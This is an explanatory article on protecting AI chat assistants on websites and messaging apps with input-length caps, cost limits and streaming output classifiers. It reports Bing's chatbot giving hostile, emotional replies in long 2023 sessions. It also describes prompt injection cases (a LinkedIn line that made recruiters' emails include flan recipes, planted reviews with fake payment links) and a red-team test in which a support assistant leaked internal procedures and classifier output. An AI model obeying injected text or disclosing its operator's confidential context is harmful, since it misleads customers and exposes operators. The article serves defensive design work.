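# Input-length caps and output classifiers as defences for AI chat and direct-message channels

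## How a customer's message reaches an AI assistant, and where it can be checked

Many businesses now answer customers through an AI assistant. The assistant is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that writes a reply to whatever text it receives. The business connects it to the chat window on its website or to its account on a messaging service such as WhatsApp or Instagram. Both are *open-text channels*, where a customer can type anything. The *operator* is the business that deploys the assistant and is responsible for what it says. Most operators rent the model from an AI company and pay according to how much text goes in and out.

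Operators commonly use two protections against unexpected customer messages and unacceptable replies from the model. An *input-length cap* limits the number of characters or tokens in a message or a whole conversation, and the operator's server enforces it before any text reaches the model. An *output classifier* is a separate model that scores the assistant's reply against a policy and can block it. A third approach restricts the actions the assistant can take rather than the text, on the view that neither of the other two is a security boundary.

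### The path of one message

For example, a lamp shop might use an AI assistant to answer its WhatsApp messages. A customer writes: "The shade on my lamp arrived cracked. Can you send a new one before Friday?"

The message goes first to the platform, which alerts the shop's server through a webhook, an automatic request that one system sends to another when something happens. According to Meta's *Typing indicators*, a guide for developers who connect to WhatsApp, this alert includes a message ID, which the server can use to mark the message as read and show the customer that a reply is coming.

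The shop can first check the message after receiving the text and before the model reads it. *Input validation* means any check made at this point, whether it tests length, format, characters or keywords, or uses a classifier to judge the message. With X's encrypted chat service, nobody can check the message earlier, because the platform carries only encrypted text that it cannot read, and the operator's own software decrypts it.

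Next the server puts together the *context*, which is everything the model reads before it replies. For the cracked lampshade it would hold four things:

- the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions to the model, which the customer normally never sees ("You answer questions about orders and products for a lamp shop. Do not offer discounts.")
- the conversation so far
- documents that the server has retrieved because they look relevant, here the returns policy and the customer's order record
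- the new message

The model processes all this as *tokens*, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and AI companies usually bill by the token. The model typically has to process the earlier conversation again at every turn, so even a five-word message at the end of a long chat involves many tokens. That is one reason to cap conversations as well as single messages. The server can also check the retrieved documents at this stage, because inspecting only what the customer typed would miss any problems in them.

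The model then writes its reply one token at a time. The server can show the reply once it is finished, or show it piece by piece as the model writes it, which is called *streaming*. An output classifier can check the reply during the writing or afterwards. Some replies can only be judged in context. "Yes, that's fine" is harmless if the customer asked about delivery on Friday, but dangerous if they asked about mixing two cleaning products. An *exchange classifier* therefore judges the reply together with the conversation that led to it. Ordinary code can also do some checks, such as removing any web address that is not on the shop's own list.

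Finally, the server sends the reply to the platform, and the customer's app displays it. The app may also add to the reply. For example, WhatsApp turns any web address in the text into a link the customer can tap, according to Meta's *Text messages*.

If the lamp shop's assistant can also take actions, such as ordering the replacement shade, another check can be placed after the model requests an action and before the server carries it out. Checking the customer's message and the assistant's reply does not cover that step.

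Any of these checks can make two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a harmless message or reply that a check blocks. For example, a check might block a question about whether a lamp could burn a child because it contains the words "burn" and "child". A *false negative* is a harmful message or reply that a check lets through. A stricter setting usually produces fewer false negatives but more false positives.

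### Why free text is harder to check than a form field

A US postcode is five digits, sometimes followed by a hyphen and four more. Because this rule fully defines the format, a program can decide whether any string fits it. A website that rejects all other strings ensures that the field contains only text in that format, although the postcode may still be the wrong one.

Customers can ask for a refund in more ways than anyone could list, and the same sentence can be a complaint from one person and a trick from another. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a form and a badly built website executes them. Those commands belong to a programming language, so a firewall can look for a definite syntax. An attack on a language model can use any wording that a person could understand, and Cloudflare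 doubts that anyone could produce a complete list, even though it sells a service that screens messages for such attacks. If nobody can list the attacks, screening can't be guaranteed to catch them all.

Databases also have a structural remedy that language models lack. A programmer can send the command and the customer's entry separately, so that the database never treats the entry as a command. A model receives the system prompt, the documents and the customer's message as one stream of tokens. Developers label which part came from whom, and AI companies train their models to give the operator's part more weight. But the labels are part of the same stream, and no mechanism separate from the model's training enforces the extra weight.

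*Prompt injection* exploits this. It is text that the model treats as instructions although the operator meant it as data. In the direct form, the attacker types the text into the chat. In the indirect form, the attacker leaves it somewhere the model will later read. Cloudflare describes a man who added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan, and who then received automated emails from recruiters with flan recipes in them. The lamp shop is also exposed to indirect injection if its assistant retrieves product reviews, since anyone can write a review.

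A *jailbreak* is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or its operator forbids. The term overlaps with prompt injection, which Cloudflare treats as one way of jailbreaking a model. But an attack can be one without being the other. The flan recipe broke no rule about forbidden content, and a customer can persuade a model to ignore its rules without disguising anything as data.

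Cloudflare also says models are hard to defend because they are probabilistic. The same message can get a sensible reply one time and a bad one the next, so passing a test once proves little. The deeper problem seems to be that everything reaches the model in a single stream. Even a model that always gave the same answer to the same message would have no firm line between instructions and data.

Length is an exception to this. A program can measure a message's length as exactly as it can test a postcode, and clever wording cannot make it miscount, but the length does not show what the message means.

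### Five failures an operator fears

The lamp shop's owner has roughly five things to worry about. The examples are invented.

1. Harmful content: the assistant answers a rude customer with insults about his religion.
2. Disclosure of internal information: the assistant recites the wholesale prices that the owner put in the system prompt.
3. A false or costly promise: the assistant offers a full refund on a two-year-old lamp, although the shop takes returns for 30 days.
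4. Unrelated use at the operator's expense: a student spends the evening having the lamp shop's assistant write his history essays.
5. Unsafe links or markup: the assistant passes on a link to a fake payment page, which it picked up from a planted review.

Only some of these problems require an attacker. A model can invent a refund policy when answering an honest customer, and the student with the essays is just using the assistant because it is free. A defence that looks only for signs of attack will therefore miss many of the problems listed.

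The list matches fairly well with the one kept by OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common software weaknesses. Its ten risks for language-model applications, outlined alongside *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, include disclosure of sensitive information, leaking of system prompts, misinformation, and careless handling of a model's output, which covers unsafe links and markup. Harmful content has no entry of its own, though it deserves one for a shop that talks to the public under its own name.

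Unrelated use falls under unbounded consumption, OWASP's term for letting people run a model without adequate limits. The deliberate version is *denial of wallet*, in which someone runs up an operator's model bill. OWASP describes doing this with a flood of requests or with fewer, unusually demanding ones. Its recommendations include a reasonable limit on the size of each input and a quota on requests from each source. A request for an essay is short, so the student would probably stay under the size limit but reach the quota.

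Since 1 October 2026, Meta has charged most businesses on WhatsApp for replies beyond the first 1,000 a month on each phone number, according to Meta's *Changelog*. This charge is on top of the cost of the model. Eligible governments and non-profits are exempt until the end of 2027, and replies are free for up to seven days in conversations that began with a tap on an advertisement. Otherwise, a bored visitor who draws a few hundred replies from the assistant uses up a significant part of the month's free allowance.

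### How long a message can be

The platforms also limit message length. Meta gives the limits for its other two services in *Send a Message* (Instagram) and *Send API Reference* (Messenger). X gives its limits in *POST direct_messages/events/new (message_create)*, which covers an older way of sending direct messages, and *POST /2/dm_conversations/with/:participant_id/messages*, which covers a newer one. SMS limits depend partly on the company that sends the messages for the business. AWS's *SMS character limits* and Twilio's *How long can a message be?* give the limits for two large providers.

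| Channel | Longest text a business can send in one message | How it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 4,096 characters | Whole |
| Instagram | Under 1,000 characters and at most 1,000 bytes | Whole |
| Messenger | Under 2,000 characters | Whole |
| X direct messages | 10,000 characters | Whole |
| SMS through AWS | 1,530 characters, or 630 outside the basic SMS alphabet | Whole, though some phones show the parts separately |
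| SMS through Twilio | 1,600 characters, or 700 outside the basic SMS alphabet | Whole, after the phone rejoins the parts |

The WhatsApp limit applies to ordinary replies. When the business starts the conversation with a pre-approved template, Meta allows only 1,024 characters of body text. The X limit applies to ordinary direct messages. X's *Send Chat Message*, which covers the encrypted service, gives no maximum length.

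Meta gives Instagram's message limit once in characters and once in bytes. A plain English letter takes one byte, but a Chinese character usually takes three and many emoji take four, so 1,000 bytes can hold only about 330 Chinese characters. Counting bytes is safer for an operator who serves customers in several languages.

An SMS message holds 140 bytes, which is enough for 160 characters of the basic alphabet, or 70 if any character falls outside it. Longer texts are split into parts of 153 or 67 characters, and the business pays for each part. AWS gives the example of a 130-character appointment reminder that needs two parts because it contains one curly apostrophe, which a language model can easily produce.

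All the figures in the table are for messages the business sends. They do not show how much a customer can type, so they do not protect the assistant from a long message. SMS comes closest to a limit in both directions. Its 140-byte limit applies to messages sent from a phone as well as to it, according to the copy of the standard in iTecSpec's *3 Services and service elements*. Even with SMS, the operator may receive a much longer message. Deutsche Telekom's *Messaging Character Limits* states that the company's messaging service joins the parts of an incoming text into a single message before passing it on. An operator that wants to cap what the model reads has to do so on its own server.

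The limits on replies also do little about the five failures. They make it awkward to get an essay written on Instagram, though the student can always ask for the next paragraph. They barely affect the costly promise, because "Yes, we will refund you in full." takes only 32 characters.

### Whole replies and streamed replies

According to the documentation for WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger and X, the operator's server sends each text message whole. An output classifier can therefore read the complete reply before the customer sees any of it, while the server can still send something else instead.

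The customer has to wait while the model writes a reply and the checks run. WhatsApp and Messenger let the business show a typing indicator in the meantime. On WhatsApp, the indicator disappears when the reply arrives or after 25 seconds, whichever comes first, so the model and all the checks must finish within that time if the indicator is to stay visible until the reply arrives. Operators have more time if they want a person to review a doubtful reply. On Messenger, Meta lets a business answer within 24 hours of the customer's message, and an approved app can have a human agent reply for up to seven days.

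In website chat, by contrast, the operator controls the page and can stream replies. Streaming makes the assistant feel much faster, but the customer may have read half of a bad reply before the classifier flags it. If the operator holds back a sentence or two at a time, the classifier can check some text before the customer sees it, but the reply appears more slowly.

Messaging apps may also be moving towards streaming. Telegram's *API changelog* records that on 31 December 2025 it added a method for bots to stream partial messages to a user while still generating them. The streamed text is a preview that lasts 30 seconds, and the bot must then send the complete message for it to stay in the chat, according to *sendMessageDraft* in the documentation for aiogram, a programming library for Telegram bots. A check that runs only before the final message would keep a false promise out of the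 chat history, but the customer could already have read it in the preview.

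## The case for limiting what customers can send

An operator can check the length of a customer's message with certainty. A message of 5,001 characters exceeds a limit of 5,000 whatever the customer meant by it, and a few lines of code can detect this almost instantly. The operator knows in advance exactly which messages the cap will block. A customer whose message is blocked gets a clear reason ("Please keep your message under 5,000 characters") and can shorten it. If a classifier wrongly flags an honest question as an attack, the customer can only guess what to change.

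A cap also blocks an overlong message before the operator has to pay for a reply. An output classifier runs after the reply is written, so the operator owes the AI company for processing the message and writing the reply even if the classifier blocks it.

Drupal, a free system for building websites, has a module that connects a site to AI models and includes a length check. The developer marcus_johansson proposed the check in *Add Input Length Limit guardrail plugin against DoW attacks*, noting that nothing limited how much text a visitor could send to an AI company through the module. "DoW" stands for denial of wallet. Very long messages could run up the bill, fill the context with an attacker's text, or exceed the *context window*, the most text a model can read at once.

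Drupal's default input limit is 5,000 characters, according to its *Input Length Limit Guardrail*. An operator can count tokens instead, and can apply the limit to the customer's last message or to the whole conversation. A customer who exceeds the limit sees the length of the text and the maximum. Drupal's *Guardrails Overview* explains that such checks run before the site contacts the AI company, so a message they stop never reaches the model.

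OWASP also recommends a size limit, warning that a very large input can use enough memory and processing time to slow or crash an application. A shop that uses a model hosted by an AI company leaves most of that work to the company, so the shop would mainly notice a higher bill.

OWASP (2026) published the latest edition of its list of ten risks on 3 August. Unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security testing for AI systems. Recorded incidents determined a quarter of the ranking and a community vote determined the rest, so the rise may reflect practitioners' worries more than actual incidents.

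Some companies also recommend caps as a defence against manipulation. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells developers that limiting the text a user can enter helps avoid prompt injection. Salesforce's *Validate User-Controlled Data Added to a Prompt* recommends length limits against attacks that draw the model into an elaborate role or imaginary setting. This is plausible, since a shorter message leaves less room for such a set-up, but OpenAI gives no figure for how much a limit helps. Some attacks depend on very long prompts, but others fit in a sentence. The cost argument is stronger, because an operator can calculate in advance how a cap will affect the bill.

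### What a conversation can cost

A *turn* is one message from the customer and one reply. The model normally rereads the whole conversation at every turn, so later turns cost more than earlier ones, even if every message is the same length.

Let S be the number of tokens in the system prompt, L the cap on each message, R the cap on each reply and n the number of turns. On the first turn the model reads at most S + L tokens. On the second it reads the system prompt, two messages and the first reply, or S + 2L + R. Adding up all the turns gives the most that the model can read in the whole conversation:

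nS + L·n(n+1)/2 + R·n(n−1)/2

Suppose the lamp shop has a 1,000-token system prompt and caps messages at 250 tokens (roughly 1,000 characters of English) and replies at 300 tokens.

| Turns | Most tokens read on the last turn | Most tokens read in the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 3,450 | 11,750 |
| 10 | 6,200 | 37,250 |
| 20 | 11,700 | 129,500 |
| 40 | 22,700 | 479,000 |

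A forty-turn conversation requires almost thirteen times as much reading as a ten-turn one. A customer could therefore keep every message under the cap all evening and still run up a large bill. Operators who cap the length of single messages also need to limit the number of turns or the length of the whole conversation.

The shop also needs to limit the length of replies. In the forty-turn conversation, the assistant's earlier replies account for 234,000 of the tokens read, compared with 205,000 for the customer's messages. The shop also pays for the model to write each reply. OpenAI also recommends limiting output length, although its stated reason is to reduce the chance of misuse. A hard limit can cut a reply off mid-sentence, so the operator should also ask for short answers in the system prompt.

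If the shop ended every conversation after ten turns, the student could start another. Four conversations of ten turns would take 149,000 tokens, less than a third of what one conversation of forty turns would take, but the limit wouldn't stop him from starting a hundred. Stopping him would require a quota for each customer, which the shop can only enforce if it can recognise the customer. WhatsApp messages normally come from an account that the shop's server can identify. Visitors to a website chat may be anonymous, which is one reason to follow OpenAI's advice and make people log in where that is practical.

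Even with a quota on requests, spending can be high if each request can be expensive, so Respan also recommends a firm ceiling on spending. Drupal's *AI usage limits* describes an add-on that lets a site cap the tokens it uses with each AI company, with separate caps for input and output. If one ceiling covers all customers, though, one person can use it up and leave everyone else without an assistant. OWASP recommends designing the system to keep some functions working under heavy load. The lamp shop, for example, could still show its returns policy and an email address.

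Actual bills can be lower than the table suggests because AI companies often charge less for text that the model has recently processed (known as *caching*), and most of a long conversation is repeated text. Bills can also be higher because any documents that the server retrieves add to the total at each turn.

An assistant that can take actions is harder to budget for because it may call the model many times to handle one message. Prompt Security, a security company, warns that a task that looks small may involve dozens of calls to models and other software. A short request could, for example, lead the assistant to retry a broken order system endlessly. The cost then has little to do with the length of the message, so the operator also needs to limit the number of steps.

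### Microsoft's limits on Bing

Microsoft introduced the best-known turn limit because of its chatbot's behaviour, not to save money. In February 2023, it released a preview of an AI chatbot in its search engine, Bing. Within days, users reported hostile and emotional replies. Prakash (2023) describes an exchange in which the chatbot wrote that it felt "betrayed and angry" after the user turned out to be a journalist. Microsoft acknowledged that sessions of 15 or more questions could make the chatbot repetitive or provoke replies in the wrong tone, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft admits long conversations with Bing’s ChatGPT mode can send it haywire*.

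Microsoft responded with a cap of five turns per session and 50 per day, announced in *The new Bing & Edge*. After the fifth turn, Bing prompted the user to start a new topic and cleared the context so that the earlier conversation could not muddle later answers. Microsoft said the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

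After complaints on social media, Microsoft soon raised the limits to six turns per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*. It later raised them to 15 and 150, according to Windows Central's *Bing Chat now supports 15 chats per session and 150 per day*. While the session limit was six, Microsoft added a turn counter below each reply because users had trouble anticipating when they would have to start again.

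This is good evidence that a company can introduce a turn limit quickly, without retraining its model, and then relax it. It is weaker evidence that the limit fixed the behaviour, because Microsoft was changing other parts of the chatbot at the same time and its announcement included no comparison of replies before and after. Five turns also may not suit a shop. Someone searching the web can start a new topic without losing much, but a customer halfway through a complaint would have to explain the problem again.

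Token use can also grow faster than the turn limit. With the lamp shop's numbers, tripling the limit from five turns to 15 would raise the most a conversation could use from 11,750 tokens to 76,500, more than six times as much.

### Choosing the limit

Most customers should never notice a well-chosen cap. *Character count*, a page of design advice for UK government services, recommends using research and data to find out how much text most users will need, then setting the limit higher than that. If few people are likely to reach the limit, a service can show the count only once the text passes a certain length.

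Genesys' *How to display a warning message for long customer questions?*, a guide to customer-service software, gives an example limit of 40 characters, with a warning at 30. The customer with the cracked lampshade could have reported the damage within that limit, but not also asked for a replacement. Law Cyborg's *Limits & Quotas*, by contrast, allows 10,000 words in a message to its AI assistant, but only ten messages in a conversation. Long documents are presumably normal in legal work. The lamp shop could look through its old customer emails and choose a limit that would have allowed nearly all of them.

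The operator also has to decide whether to count characters or tokens. Customers can understand a limit in characters, and a counter beside the text box can show how many remain. Tokens correspond more closely to the operator's bill and the model's input limit. The *Content Length* documentation for PromptGate, a tool that screens text sent to a model, estimates about four characters per token. At that rate, Drupal's default of 5,000 characters is about 1,250 tokens.

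But the ratio of characters to tokens varies. Japanese text, emoji and strings of random characters usually need more tokens per character than English prose. Models also divide text into tokens differently. By default, Drupal uses the method for GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so a shop that uses a different model could get a slightly wrong count. A sensible compromise is to show customers a character limit and have the server also check a token limit, set high enough that it rarely blocks a message within the character limit.

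A limit on the whole conversation controls cost better than a limit on each message, but customers may find it harder to anticipate. An example from Drupal allows 1,000 tokens for the whole chat history. If the lamp shop used that setting and the count included replies, a customer and an assistant who both wrote messages of the maximum length would exceed it at the customer's third message. The error message suggests starting a new session, which may puzzle a customer whose third message was no longer than the first.

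### Rejecting, shortening or summarising

Rejecting a message that is too long is the simplest option, and usually the fairest. The customer knows the assistant hasn't read the message and can decide what to leave out. The page should keep the text in the box so that the customer can edit it without retyping it.

If the server instead cuts off the end of the message, the assistant may answer without having seen the request, because many people describe the problem first and put the question last. The customer would get a confident answer to only part of the message and might not realise why it was wrong.

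Cutting the conversation history does less harm, because the oldest messages often matter least. Suppose the lamp shop's server gave the model only the latest ten messages and the nine replies between them. A forty-turn conversation would then use at most 223,250 tokens, less than half the original figure. However, if the customer gave an order number in the first message, the assistant might ask for it again in the twelfth. The server could avoid this by storing such details separately.

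A summary can preserve more of the conversation, but a model has to write it. Summarising a single long message makes little sense, because the operator still pays for a model to read the whole text, and an attacker's instructions would still reach that model. Summarising a long history can save money, because the assistant then reads a short summary at every later turn. Law Cyborg advises its users to ask the assistant for a summary and paste it into a new conversation, but a lamp shop's customers are unlikely to do this.

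### Enforcing the limit

A limit in the customer's browser gives immediate feedback, but it can't replace the one on the server, because anyone with some technical knowledge can bypass the page and send a request directly. On WhatsApp or Instagram, the operator doesn't control the text box.

A character limit in the browser still matters to honest customers. In *Allow setting the maxlenght of chatbot messages*, omarlopesino asked for a Drupal setting to limit the characters a visitor could enter before sending a message. GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant, uses official guidance to answer questions and also has a character limit. According to GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), the designers made sure that screen readers announce the limit in the mobile app to people who can't see it.

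An operator can also weaken a cap by accident when combining it with other checks. In Drupal's system, each check that finds a problem adds a score, normally 1.0, and the site blocks the message if the total reaches a threshold. Several weak signs can therefore add up, as in Drupal's example of three checks that each score 0.4 and together pass a threshold of 1.0. But if the operator sets the threshold at 1.5, a message that is too long will get through unless another check also finds a problem, so the length check should be able to block a message on its own.

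### Keeping text short enough for a classifier

A cap can also help the checks that come after it. Like the assistant, a classifier built on a language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. If a message is longer than that, the software might refuse it, ignore the end or split it into parts. An attacker could hide harmful text in the ignored end. When the message is split, the classifier may judge each part without the context that makes it harmful.

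Suppose a classifier can read only 500 tokens of a message, and the shop accepts messages of up to 2,000. An attacker could put harmful text in the 1,500 tokens the classifier doesn't read, and the assistant would still read it. If the shop capped messages at 250 tokens, the classifier could read every message in full.

This benefit depends on the classifier, so an operator should check its documented limit before choosing a cap. The cap and the limit must use the same measure, because the classifier may divide text into tokens differently from the assistant. Instructions that accompany the message may also count towards the classifier's limit.

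An exchange classifier has to read far more text. By the tenth turn of the lamp shop's chat, the messages and replies could total 5,500 tokens, excluding the system prompt. Capping each message would not keep the conversation within a 500-token limit, so the operator would have to shorten the conversation or use a classifier that can read more.

### Other checks on incoming text

Cloud APIM's *Characters count validation* describes a tool that can set a minimum message length as well as a maximum, to reject messages too short to mean anything, and gives 10 characters as an example. That minimum might suit a form that asks for a description, but in a chat it would block "Yes", which is a good answer if the assistant has just asked whether to send a replacement.

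*Format checks*, such as the postcode test, work well when the operator can replace open text with something narrower. OpenAI says a dropdown menu with validated choices can be more secure than a free-text field. The lamp shop could let customers choose "damaged item" or "late delivery" from a menu and type only an order number. The server would then check that the choice was on the menu and the order number had the right format. This removes much of the opportunity for manipulation, but also much of the reason for having an open-text channel.

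*Character normalisation* converts different ways of encoding the same text into a standard form and may remove characters that the customer can't see. An invisible character in the middle of a forbidden word could prevent a filter from recognising it, so the operator should normalise the text before applying a keyword list. Salesforce recommends a list of acceptable characters and mentions zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. Removing all of them would cause problems because Persian spelling and some emoji use them.

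*Keyword and pattern checks* look for particular words or arrangements of characters. *General defences for LLM-based Agents*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IIS, describes the simplest version, a blacklist that flags any message containing a suspicious word. The check is fast and always gives the same result for the same text, but it tests only the wording, not the intention behind it.

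Patterns are more reliable when what the operator wants to find has a fixed form. GOV.UK Chat checks questions for phone numbers, email addresses and payment card numbers, according to the technical record published by the government department DSIT. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. It does this before storing the question or sending it to a model, which also protects the user's privacy. The lamp shop couldn't copy the rule exactly, because a customer may need to give an email address for the assistant to find an order. And if the shop's order numbers had 16 digits, the check could reject them as card numbers.

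A *prompt classifier* uses a model to judge what the incoming message means. *govuk-chat* describes the one in GOV.UK Chat, which checks for attempted jailbreaks and returns a pass or a fail. Drupal offers another kind that tests whether a message concerns a permitted topic. That could catch the student's essay requests, which contain no suspicious words but have nothing to do with lamps.

Prompt classifiers can recognise meanings that no word list would cover, but they lack the certainty that makes a length cap attractive. Drupal describes its topic check as non-deterministic, meaning that the same message may pass one time and fail another. Testers found GOV.UK Chat resilient overall but, according to DSIT, warned that nobody could guarantee that every jailbreak attempt would fail.

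Adobe documents a system in which a check can pass a modified version of a message to the model instead of blocking it. A shop could use this to replace a card number with asterisks and still answer the customer's question. The order of the checks matters because later checks run on the altered text. Drupal lets a site's administrator run certain checks on the original message before any others can rewrite it.

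The prompt classifier should normally come last, since it is a model that the operator has to run or pay for. Fraunhofer IIS even describes using a more powerful model for this job than for the assistant. Checking length first saves the shop from paying to classify a 100,000-character message that it would reject anyway.

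## The case for checking the reply

An assistant that can only write text can harm the customer only through its replies, and most of the harm it can do to the operator also comes through them. A false promise costs the lamp shop the same amount whether a customer tricked the model with one short message, pressed it for forty turns, planted text in a product review, or asked an honest question that the model got wrong. A check on incoming text has to recognise each kind of attack, and it can't help with the honest question. An output classifier can handle all four cases the same way, by checking the reply before the customer sees it.

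*HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a technical report on an output classifier from Astroware AI, gives examples of harmful replies that a check on the message could miss. A conversation can escalate slowly through messages that each look acceptable. A retrieved document can contain a prompt injection. A model can also produce harmful content unprompted, for example by answering a harmless question about how poisonous a pesticide is and then, several paragraphs later, explaining how to make it.

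Checking the reply can also avoid blocking honest customers. A parent's question about whether a lamp could burn a child may trigger an input filter, but the reply, which tells the parent to keep the lamp out of reach, is harmless. And if someone asks for something forbidden and the model refuses, there is nothing to block. Lenin and colleagues label replies on this principle. They count a refusal as safe however harmful the request, but count a reply as unsafe if it opens with a refusal and then gives the harmful instructions.

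The operator also knows much more about what its assistant should say than about what customers will type. The lamp shop, for example, knows its own returns policy. Operators learn some of this by reading the assistant's answers. DNSFilter, a content-filtering company, had its support bot draft replies to particular scenarios so that staff could check them. According to IT Brew's *DNSFilter’s support bot is moving on to bigger and better things* (2026), some of the replies were bad enough that the company had to add "Never say this" rules. The model may still break a rule like that if it is in the system prompt, but a separate check on the reply can catch the violation.

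### A support assistant that kept only some of its secrets

*I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please* (El Yadini, 2026) describes a test by the security company Quarkslab of a client's customer-support assistant. The assistant refused every direct question about itself and never revealed its system prompt, but the testers still obtained internal procedures written for support staff, details of the software tools it used and the output of its safety classifier. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only reliable fix, because the client had put its protection in the system prompt, where it applied to the question and not to the answer.

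The testers' first 129 attempts all failed. An operator who stopped testing then would have thought the assistant was safe, which is a good reason not to judge a defence by how many suspicious questions it turns away.

"Only" seems too strong, though, because the client could also have prevented the disclosure by keeping the staff procedures out of the model's context. The case also doesn't show that every output classifier would have worked. A procedure for support staff contains nothing violent, hateful or dangerous, so a classifier for harmful content would probably have let it through. The client needed a check for confidential information.

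### Three ways to arrange the check

An operator can classify the reply after the customer has seen it, hold it back until a classifier passes it, or score it while it streams.

Classifying a reply that the customer has already read adds no delay, but it can't prevent harm. Lenin and colleagues consider it suitable for auditing replies in batches and inadequate for live chat. It still has some use for a small shop. If the classifier runs overnight and flags a reply that promised a refund, the owner can write to the customer the next morning before the misunderstanding gets worse.

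Holding the reply back until the classifier has checked it gives the strongest protection, since the customer never sees a blocked reply. This suits messaging services such as WhatsApp, but in website chat the operator has to give up streaming. Some software can check replies only this way. Drupal's *Add streaming-aware guardrails that can buffer and evaluate content in real-time* explains that the checks in its AI module work only on complete output, so a site may have to reassemble a streamed reply before checking it. The developers propose new checks that would collect and test part of a reply as it arrives.

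A common compromise is to check the reply in pieces, holding each one back until it passes. This is the default in Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI models, according to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, and in Amazon's Bedrock service, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. Both companies also let the operator send text to the customer immediately and check it in the background.

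With background checking, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. If the lamp shop limits replies to 300 tokens, or roughly 1,200 characters, a customer could read nearly all of a bad reply before the warning came. Microsoft suggests holding text back for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and checking in the background for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing assistants. Microsoft (2023) required customers to apply for approval when it introduced background checking, but it now lists all customers as eligible. AWS warns that Bedrock can't mask sensitive information in this mode, because the customer already has a phone number, for example, by the time the check finds it.

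The default setting may not be the cautious one. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, a guide to the company's free software for adding checks to an assistant, explains that by default the software shows the customer each piece of text before checking it. A piece is normally 200 tokens, which would be two-thirds of the lamp shop's longest reply. Changing one setting makes the software check each piece first. If a check fails, the stream ends with an error in a format meant for programs, so the shop's page has to turn it into a message customers can understand, such as "Sorry, I can't finish that answer. Would you like to speak to a person?"

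The size of each piece matters too. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) says that, for assistants that take actions, Bedrock checks the reply every 50 characters by default, and that a larger interval means fewer checks. Suppose the lamp shop's assistant writes, "We will refund you in full if you return the lamp within 30 days." The first 50 characters leave out "within 30 days". A classifier that looks for false promises might reasonably block this fragment, although the whole sentence states the shop's policy correctly.

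NVIDIA's software gives the classifier the last 50 tokens of the previous piece along with the new one, so that it can check sentences that cross the boundary. This helps it classify new text that depends on earlier text, but not text whose meaning depends on words the model hasn't written yet.

### Stopping too early or too late

Any check on an unfinished reply is difficult because whether the reply is safe may depend on how it ends. Suppose a customer asks about putting a 100-watt bulb in a lamp made for 40 watts, and the reply begins "A 100-watt bulb will fit". It may continue with "but it could set fire to the shade", which is a warning the customer needs, or "so go ahead", which is dangerous. If the classifier stops the reply at "fit", it may cut off the warning, but if it waits, the customer may read the dangerous advice before it acts.

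Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained several classifiers only on finished replies, then tested each on whole replies and on replies that grew one token at a time. The largest classifier wrongly flagged about 7% of harmless replies when it read them whole and about 37% when it judged them as they grew. The smaller classifiers also did worse on growing replies, but the drop was smaller.

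Li and colleagues attribute this to training the classifier on finished text and then using it on unfinished text. Repetition probably contributes too, because a classifier that follows the stream can raise a false alarm at every token, while one that reads the finished reply can do so only once. Either way, a classifier's accuracy on finished replies isn't a reliable guide to how it will do in a streaming chat.

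### How HaloGuard 2.0 decides when to stop

As a chat model writes a reply, HaloGuard 2.0 estimates at every token the probability that the reply so far is harmful. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also use this method. HaloGuard is a small language model in which the part that writes text is replaced by a layer that turns the model's internal state into a probability, so it can score a token without writing out a verdict.

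HaloGuard checks the user's message as well as the reply, which makes it a limited exchange classifier. Lenin and colleagues leave the scoring of whole conversations for later work, so HaloGuard may only partly detect the slow escalation that they use to argue for output checks.

HaloGuard stops a reply if one token scores at least 0.975, or if two tokens in a row each score at least 0.70. Here are two invented replies, each six tokens long:

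| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Token 5 | Token 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Reply B | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reply A finishes normally because the two tokens that score above 0.70 aren't next to each other and neither reaches 0.975. If the rule were to stop at the first score above 0.70, the reply would have ended at its second token. Reply B stops at its fourth token because the third and fourth both score above 0.70. Waiting for a score of 0.975 would have let through one more token.

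The 0.975 limit is for very short answers. Suppose a customer asks whether it is safe to mix two cleaning products that together give off a poisonous gas, and the assistant answers "Yes". If that token scores 0.98, HaloGuard can stop the reply without a second token to confirm the score. Lenin and colleagues rejected any rule that couldn't stop a harmful reply of one to three tokens. They point out that a rule that requires a long run of high scores can do well on standard tests, where most harmful replies are long, and still be unable to catch a short one.

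The separate version for 17 languages doesn't meet this standard. It stops a reply only when three tokens in a row score at least 0.675, so it can't stop a one-word "Yes" in any language. For a shop whose assistant writes brief replies, this could matter more than a difference of a few points on a benchmark.

Once HaloGuard has flagged a reply, later low scores can't reverse the decision. The operator chooses whether the server ends the reply, replaces the rest of it with something safe, or lets it finish and sends it to a person for review.

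HaloGuard may still stop any harmful reply late, after the customer has seen the tokens between the start of the harm and the stop. If operators can't accept this for the most serious kinds of harm, Lenin and colleagues advise them to hold back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

### Teaching a classifier where the harm begins

A label that covers a whole reply isn't enough to train a classifier like this. If a reply opens with three harmless sentences and then gives dangerous advice, labelling all of it "harmful" teaches the classifier that the harmless sentences are harmful too.

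Lenin and colleagues instead mark the *onset*, the first character of the earliest passage that makes the reply unsafe. They label every token before the onset safe and every token from there on unsafe. For replies that change from safe to unsafe, they weight mistakes within 16 tokens of the onset five times as heavily at first and three times as heavily in a later round of training, because those tokens determine when the classifier stops a reply.

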